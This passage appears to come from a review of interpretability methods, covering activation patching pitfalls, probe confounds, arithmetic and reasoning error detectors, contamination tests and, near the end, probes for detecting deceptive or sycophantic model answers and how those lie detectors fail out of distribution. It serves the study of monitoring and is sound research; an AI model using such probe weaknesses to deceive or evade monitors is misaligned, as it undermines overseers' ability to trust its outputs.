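| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

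The output therefore uses the digit position from this route but does not use the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient there with an R² of 0.96. The near-perfect transfer for $D$ also rules out a faulty patch as the cause of the two null results.

Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quotient is a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the operations that help it combine $N$, $B$ and $D$ at the output can produce related values elsewhere. When the researchers kept only about a fifth of the attention connections, the models still got 93.4% of problems right, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output mostly by separate paths. The researchers did not work out how the models combine these values at the output. The output positions may compute their own quotient, so the results do not rule out the formula as a description of the whole calculation.

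In other cases, patching results support the probe's. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model lists of 29 numbers in which the differences between neighbours start to repeat. To continue a list, the model has to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. A linear probe read that difference at the earlier position with an R² above 0.8 after the first several layers. The researchers then ran the model on a list in which every number was 100, copying in the state from the earlier position of a normal list and the vectors that direct the final token's attention. Doing this from layer 14 onward clearly raised the probability of 100 plus the earlier difference. That position evidently supplies the information needed to continue the list. But the researchers copied the whole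 state, which may also hold the two neighbouring numbers, so the model could have subtracted them later.

### A right answer in the state and a wrong one in the output

A model can also fail to use a value that it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports an early case in a bidirectional LSTM trained to supply missing Basque suffixes. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix, its state largely contained the information for the right one. However, the probes were small neural networks and may have computed some of that information instead of reading it from the state.

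Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied such errors in 16 language models. Each prompt assigned eight tasks to eight entities at random, continued with 64 random tokens, and ended with a question about one entity's task. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the right task from the state at the end of the prompt, then tested it on prompts that the model got wrong. Across the 14 models with enough errors, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random. When the researchers changed only the entity in the question, the probe's prediction tended to change with it, so the probe was not simply detecting which tasks appeared in the prompt.

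They then used the probe to change the output. On a similar task with six pairs, they compared the probe's prediction $\hat{c}$ with the model's answer $e$. If the two differed, they moved the state from the average for $e$ toward the average for $\hat{c}$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average state for task $c$ in the training data, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. Unlike the correction of the LSTM, this does not require the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. The table gives results for four of them. The last three columns give the share of wrong answers that each change repaired:

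| Model | Accuracy before and after | Toward the probe's prediction | Random direction, same size | Toward the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The cost was that some right answers became wrong. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of them survived.

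These results show that the state held usable information about the right task and that the chosen layer could control the output, but not that the model normally reads the task from the directions the researchers changed. The change writes the probe's prediction into the state, so the probe may be performing a step that the model failed to perform.

In a separate implementation with a fixed layer, the repair fixed at most 19% of the errors in four small models. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies, one on hallucinations and one on clinical questions, in which probes detected errors but interventions failed to correct them.

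### Patches that act through inactive directions

Even a patch that produces exactly the predicted output can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit passes the input on to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could change the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The states differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change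 the third unit, which normally determines the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching along one direction in layer 8's feed-forward sublayer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the whole sublayer did not reduce it at all. After they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, both before and after the same removal.

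Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such effects are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of the predictions, which they would count as finding nothing. They argue that the removal check can reject a good direction. When they apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, patching 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

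We get that figure only if we leave the direction shorter after the removal. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Checking whether a patched state could occur naturally doesn't distinguish them either, because neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the result of patching the third unit, ever occurs.

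Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component that contains it is a simpler safeguard. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the component has none, the direction patch has probably disturbed a balance that normally keeps the component from affecting the answer. Patches can also mislead when values overlap. In Merin's re-test of Kudo and colleagues' work, a patch meant to change an intermediate result had its effect through a copied digit.

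### Null results and combined changes

If changing a value has no effect, the network may not use the value, or it may have restored it from elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Ouro also restored its answer after a single early replacement. Some networks also have backup components that become active only when another component stops working.

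A recurrent network without attention has fewer ways to recover from an intervention, because it cannot go back to earlier tokens. But the intervention has to cover everything the network carries forward. In an LSTM, that means the hidden state and the memory cell in every layer, which is why Giulianelli and colleagues changed both in each layer of their two-layer LSTM.

A null result therefore needs a positive control, in which the same kind of change at the same place affects something that the network certainly uses. In the base-digit study, the donors that differed in $D$ served as this control. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, moving the state toward the right answer repaired only 18% of the errors, so even a perfect probe could have repaired few errors at that layer. The 10% repaired by moving the state toward the probe's prediction is therefore weak evidence that the probe was at fault. Ravulapalli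 and colleagues also changed the state just before the output, which repaired at least 99% of errors and confirmed that their code worked.

Changing one thing at a time can also hide how two values combine. Suppose a network holds 3 and 5 in separate places and outputs 15. It might compute either of these:

$$ab \qquad \text{or} \qquad 5a + 3b - 15$$

Replacing the 3 with 4 gives 20 under both formulas, and replacing the 5 with 7 gives 21 under both. Only replacing both numbers separates them, since the product is then 28 and the weighted sum is 26. (Starting from other problems would also expose the difference here.)

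In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) studied pairs of components in which one feeds into the other. They used the connection between the two to predict which kind of interaction single patches would miss. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, that interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together. Single patches always detected some of it, but they gave much weaker evidence.

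Kadu and colleagues also tested whether an effect measured with single patches holds when another component changes. In the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name, they fixed the output of a late attention head and changed an earlier head that feeds into it. The late head's effect on the answer changed by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, so the effect held for this pair.

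## Do probes still work on inputs unlike their training data?

A probe can be useful as a monitor even if the network doesn't use the value the probe reads, but only if the probe works on inputs that its builders did not choose. Held-out data can't test this when it comes from the same source as the training data. For example, if the second operand is always two more than the first, a probe can get the 3 in 3 + 5 by subtracting 2 from the 5. It will be right on every held-out problem from the same source, but on 3 + 9 it will read the first operand as 7.

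In real datasets, length, wording or position often correlates with the label. If 90% of a model's long answers are wrong and 90% of its short ones are right, a probe that detects only length will tell right answers from wrong ones with 90% accuracy on similar held-out data. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced dataset where length is unrelated to correctness, and to 10% where the pattern is reversed. A score far below chance therefore suggests that the probe relies on something other than the label.

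In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the statements, their AUROC (the share of true–false pairs that a probe ranks in the right order) was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked the false statement higher in nearly every pair. The early layers may represent whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, and "not" reverses what that implies about truth. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

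A probe can score well by recognising which dataset an input came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using one benchmark for each type. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the effects of benchmark identity, number of answer options and response length. Neither result shows whether the model represents the three types differently. The probes could have reached 100% just by recognising the benchmark, and because each type came from a single benchmark, removing the effects of benchmark identity would also have removed any real difference between the types.

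### Detecting errors in addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is about to make an arithmetic mistake. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000 and probed its hidden state at the equals sign. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and all but one of its 3,329 wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, so they probed only for that digit. Their dataset had 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers.

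They first trained some probes to predict the digit the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct digit. Linear regression failed at both tasks, but circular probes, logistic classifiers and small neural networks predicted both digits with over 90% accuracy in the last layers. A probe that copied the model's output would match the correct digit only about half the time in this dataset, so the states must contain further information about the sum.

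The probe may do some of the addition itself, so that information need not be a finished answer. Sun and colleagues checked this by probing for the operands at layer 5, where they could read each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. The sum became readable only much later, which they took as evidence that the probes do not simply add the operands. But later layers may mix the operands in ways that make the sum easier for a probe to compute. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

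They then built five error detectors. On held-out additions, most had an accuracy above 90% and some came close to 95%, where guessing gives 50%. The last column of the table shows how versions trained on additions of three- to five-digit numbers did in a harder test, on reasoning that the model wrote in ordinary language:

| Detector | How it flags an error | Accuracy on free-form reasoning |
|---|---|---|
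| Two circular probes, trained separately | The predicted output and the predicted correct digit differ | 61% |
| Two logistic classifiers, trained separately | The same | 68% |
| Two circular probes, trained together | The difference between their angles gives a probability | 69% |
| Two small neural networks, trained separately | The predicted output and the predicted correct digit differ | 70% |
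| One small neural network | It predicts directly whether the answer is right | 72% |

The detectors trained directly on correctness could succeed by identifying difficult problems, without representing either digit. Wen and colleagues found that errors in Qwen3-4B cluster where a carry is close to changing. If the same is true of Gemma, a detector could do well by flagging sums just below or above a multiple of 100, such as 352 + 247 = 599. Few correctly answered problems would be flagged, because the model gets 99% of all additions right. Training a classifier on the operands alone would show how accurate a detector could be using this shortcut, but Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with the 50% baseline.

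The balanced dataset also differs from normal use. The model made errors in 1.04% of all the additions tested. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. In 10,000 additions, it would flag 99 of the 104 errors along with 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would mark a real error.

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues took word problems from GSM8K that require only addition, put in new three-digit numbers, and had the model write each step as an equation. The detectors trained on bare additions reached about 85% accuracy on these steps without retraining. Detectors trained on the word problems scored between 80% and 90%, so the change of setting made little difference to accuracy.

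However, the equations still looked much like the training data, and the probes still read the state at an equals sign. In free-form reasoning, they read the state at whatever token came just before the result, and accuracy fell to the 61–72% in the table. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best for each detector on the test data. Information about the correct answer transferred less well than information about the model's own output. The neural network probes read the output digit with 85% accuracy but the correct digit with only 69%.

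A step's position in the solution may also have helped the detectors trained on word problems. The researchers used the first wrong equation from each solution, or the first equation if all were right, so correct steps always came from the start of a solution while errors could come later. Detectors trained on bare additions could not have learned this pattern, which makes their 85% more convincing. But later steps also tend to have larger totals, and these detectors may have reacted to those.

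Shuffling labels within each position can measure how much position contributes to a probe's performance. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so they could learn the success rate at each position but nothing about individual states. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

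### Finding failures in longer reasoning

The text of a long solution can itself reveal that something has gone wrong, for example when the model keeps backtracking. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore compared every probe with the strongest baseline they could find that uses no hidden states. They decided in advance that a probe's AUROC had to exceed the baseline's by at least 0.05 to count as evidence that it uses information in the hidden states. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on nearly 36,000 hard maths problems, with at least four attempts at each:

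| Task and measure | Model | Probe | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? (AUROC) | 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Which step ruined the solution? (share found within two steps) | 4B | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| | 8B | 0.429 | 0.503 |
| Was the problem out of reach from the start? (AUROC) | 4B | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| | 8B | 0.646 | 0.666 |

For the final answer, the baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the position of the answer, the length of the sentences and how often the model checked its work. The hidden states added a small but real amount of information. A logistic regression on the same features was a weaker baseline, scoring only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have exceeded the margin over it in both models.

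The overall score also hid large differences between kinds of failure. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B probe missed 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested, and 81% of those that it could no longer rescue from some point partway through.

To find the step that ruined a solution, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in each wrong attempt. They looked for the first step after which at most 10% of continuations reached the right answer, both from that point and from every later one. These steps typically come about 70% to 75% of the way into a solution, so the baseline was a rule that always picks the same fraction of the way through. In the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs.

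The hidden states may still contain the information. In every run, either the probe or the rule, but not both, found the right step in roughly a third of the solutions. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. The labels were noisy because they came from only a few continuations at each point. The researchers also found that they had read the states earlier in the text than intended, and in about half of the solutions the state for the final step came from an earlier step.

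In the third task, the probe had to distinguish problems the model lost its way on from problems it could not solve from any starting point. A classifier on the hidden states did worse than the baseline. Using transcoder features, which re-express part of a layer's computation through a much larger set of mostly inactive units, raised its AUROC to 0.667 at 4B and 0.721 at 8B. These scores beat the baseline by 0.049 and 0.055, so only the 8B model met the margin. The transcoder features come from the same layers, so the hidden states contained useful information that the classifier could not extract directly.

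### When two sets of texts differ

Braun's test for whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data has a similar problem. Its probe has to separate suspect texts from reference texts that the model was not trained on, and it can do this using only a difference in topic, style or length, even if the model has memorized none of the suspect texts.

Braun therefore first trained a "blind" classifier that uses nothing the model computed beyond its input embeddings. Its inputs are the average of those embeddings, short character sequences, measures of length and punctuation, and the text's likelihood under a different model. This classifier was 86% accurate on WikiMIA, a dataset whose two sets of texts come from before and after a cutoff date. Braun therefore draws no conclusion from probes on such data, however accurate they are. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a large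 text collection, the blind classifier scored 49% to 52%, so the sets were well matched. Probing on these texts gave no evidence that the Pythia models recognised the ones they were trained on.

Braun also cites results from other researchers' earlier probe, which show how much the choice of texts can matter. The probe's AUROC was 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose builders had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data. Those questions appeared only once or twice in the training data, so the drop may partly reflect weaker memorization.

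Subtracting the blind classifier's accuracy from the probe's can falsely indicate contamination. In Braun's simulations without contamination, this happened 3% of the time when the blind classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features to fit on the same number of texts, the blind classifier became less accurate, so the probe seemed to add more.

The method instead measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. For comparison, Braun splits the reference texts into two groups that are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the real sets. The model has seen neither group, so any change in accuracy over the layers must come from differences in the texts. On WikiMIA, accuracy on these placebo groups varied by up to 29 percentage points and peaked in the middle layers. Surface differences alone can therefore produce a peak that could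 easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had computed or remembered something.

Random assignment mostly avoids this problem. One of the deliberately contaminated models was trained on a random subset of a benchmark's questions, and the blind classifier could not tell those questions from the rest (51% accuracy).

### Truthfulness and deception

Probes for truthfulness and deception often do much worse outside their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. On nine of the ten, probes trained on part of the dataset classified the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. A standard probe, trained on simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 across the ten, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single set of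 instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice was based on the test results.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the features such probes rely on. They built three test sets in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or broke an instruction. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". Each of the eight existing linear probes they tested failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on facts that included answers in conflict with instructions. The training data was therefore a larger problem than the probes' linear form.

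Another remedy is to change the labels. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a small neural network to predict whether the added word was correct. Every answer was equally likely to appear with either word, so length and phrasing alone could not reveal the label. They trained only on the TriviaQA dataset and also tested on two others. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC was:

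| Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right or wrong | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Added word right or wrong | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |

The new labels gave better transfer in five of six comparisons across three models, but they may not be the only reason, since the two kinds of probe also read the state at different tokens. Linear probes did worse than the neural network in most tests, which Bhandari and colleagues took as a sign that a single direction misses part of the information about correctness. But the new label depends on whether the answer and the added word match. This is like an "exclusive or", which a linear probe can't compute from separate encodings of the two. The neural network's advantage may come from combining them, even if the model encodes correctness linearly.

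A model may have a general representation of truth even if probes transfer poorly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task usually failed on others and argued that models represent truth differently in each. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, factual and fictional truth. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, or when a prompt told it to be dishonest and the user expected false statements.

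A single linear probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each of them, so a shared direction existed, even though training on one kind of data had not produced it. This result does not show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie, because its training data included every kind it was tested on.
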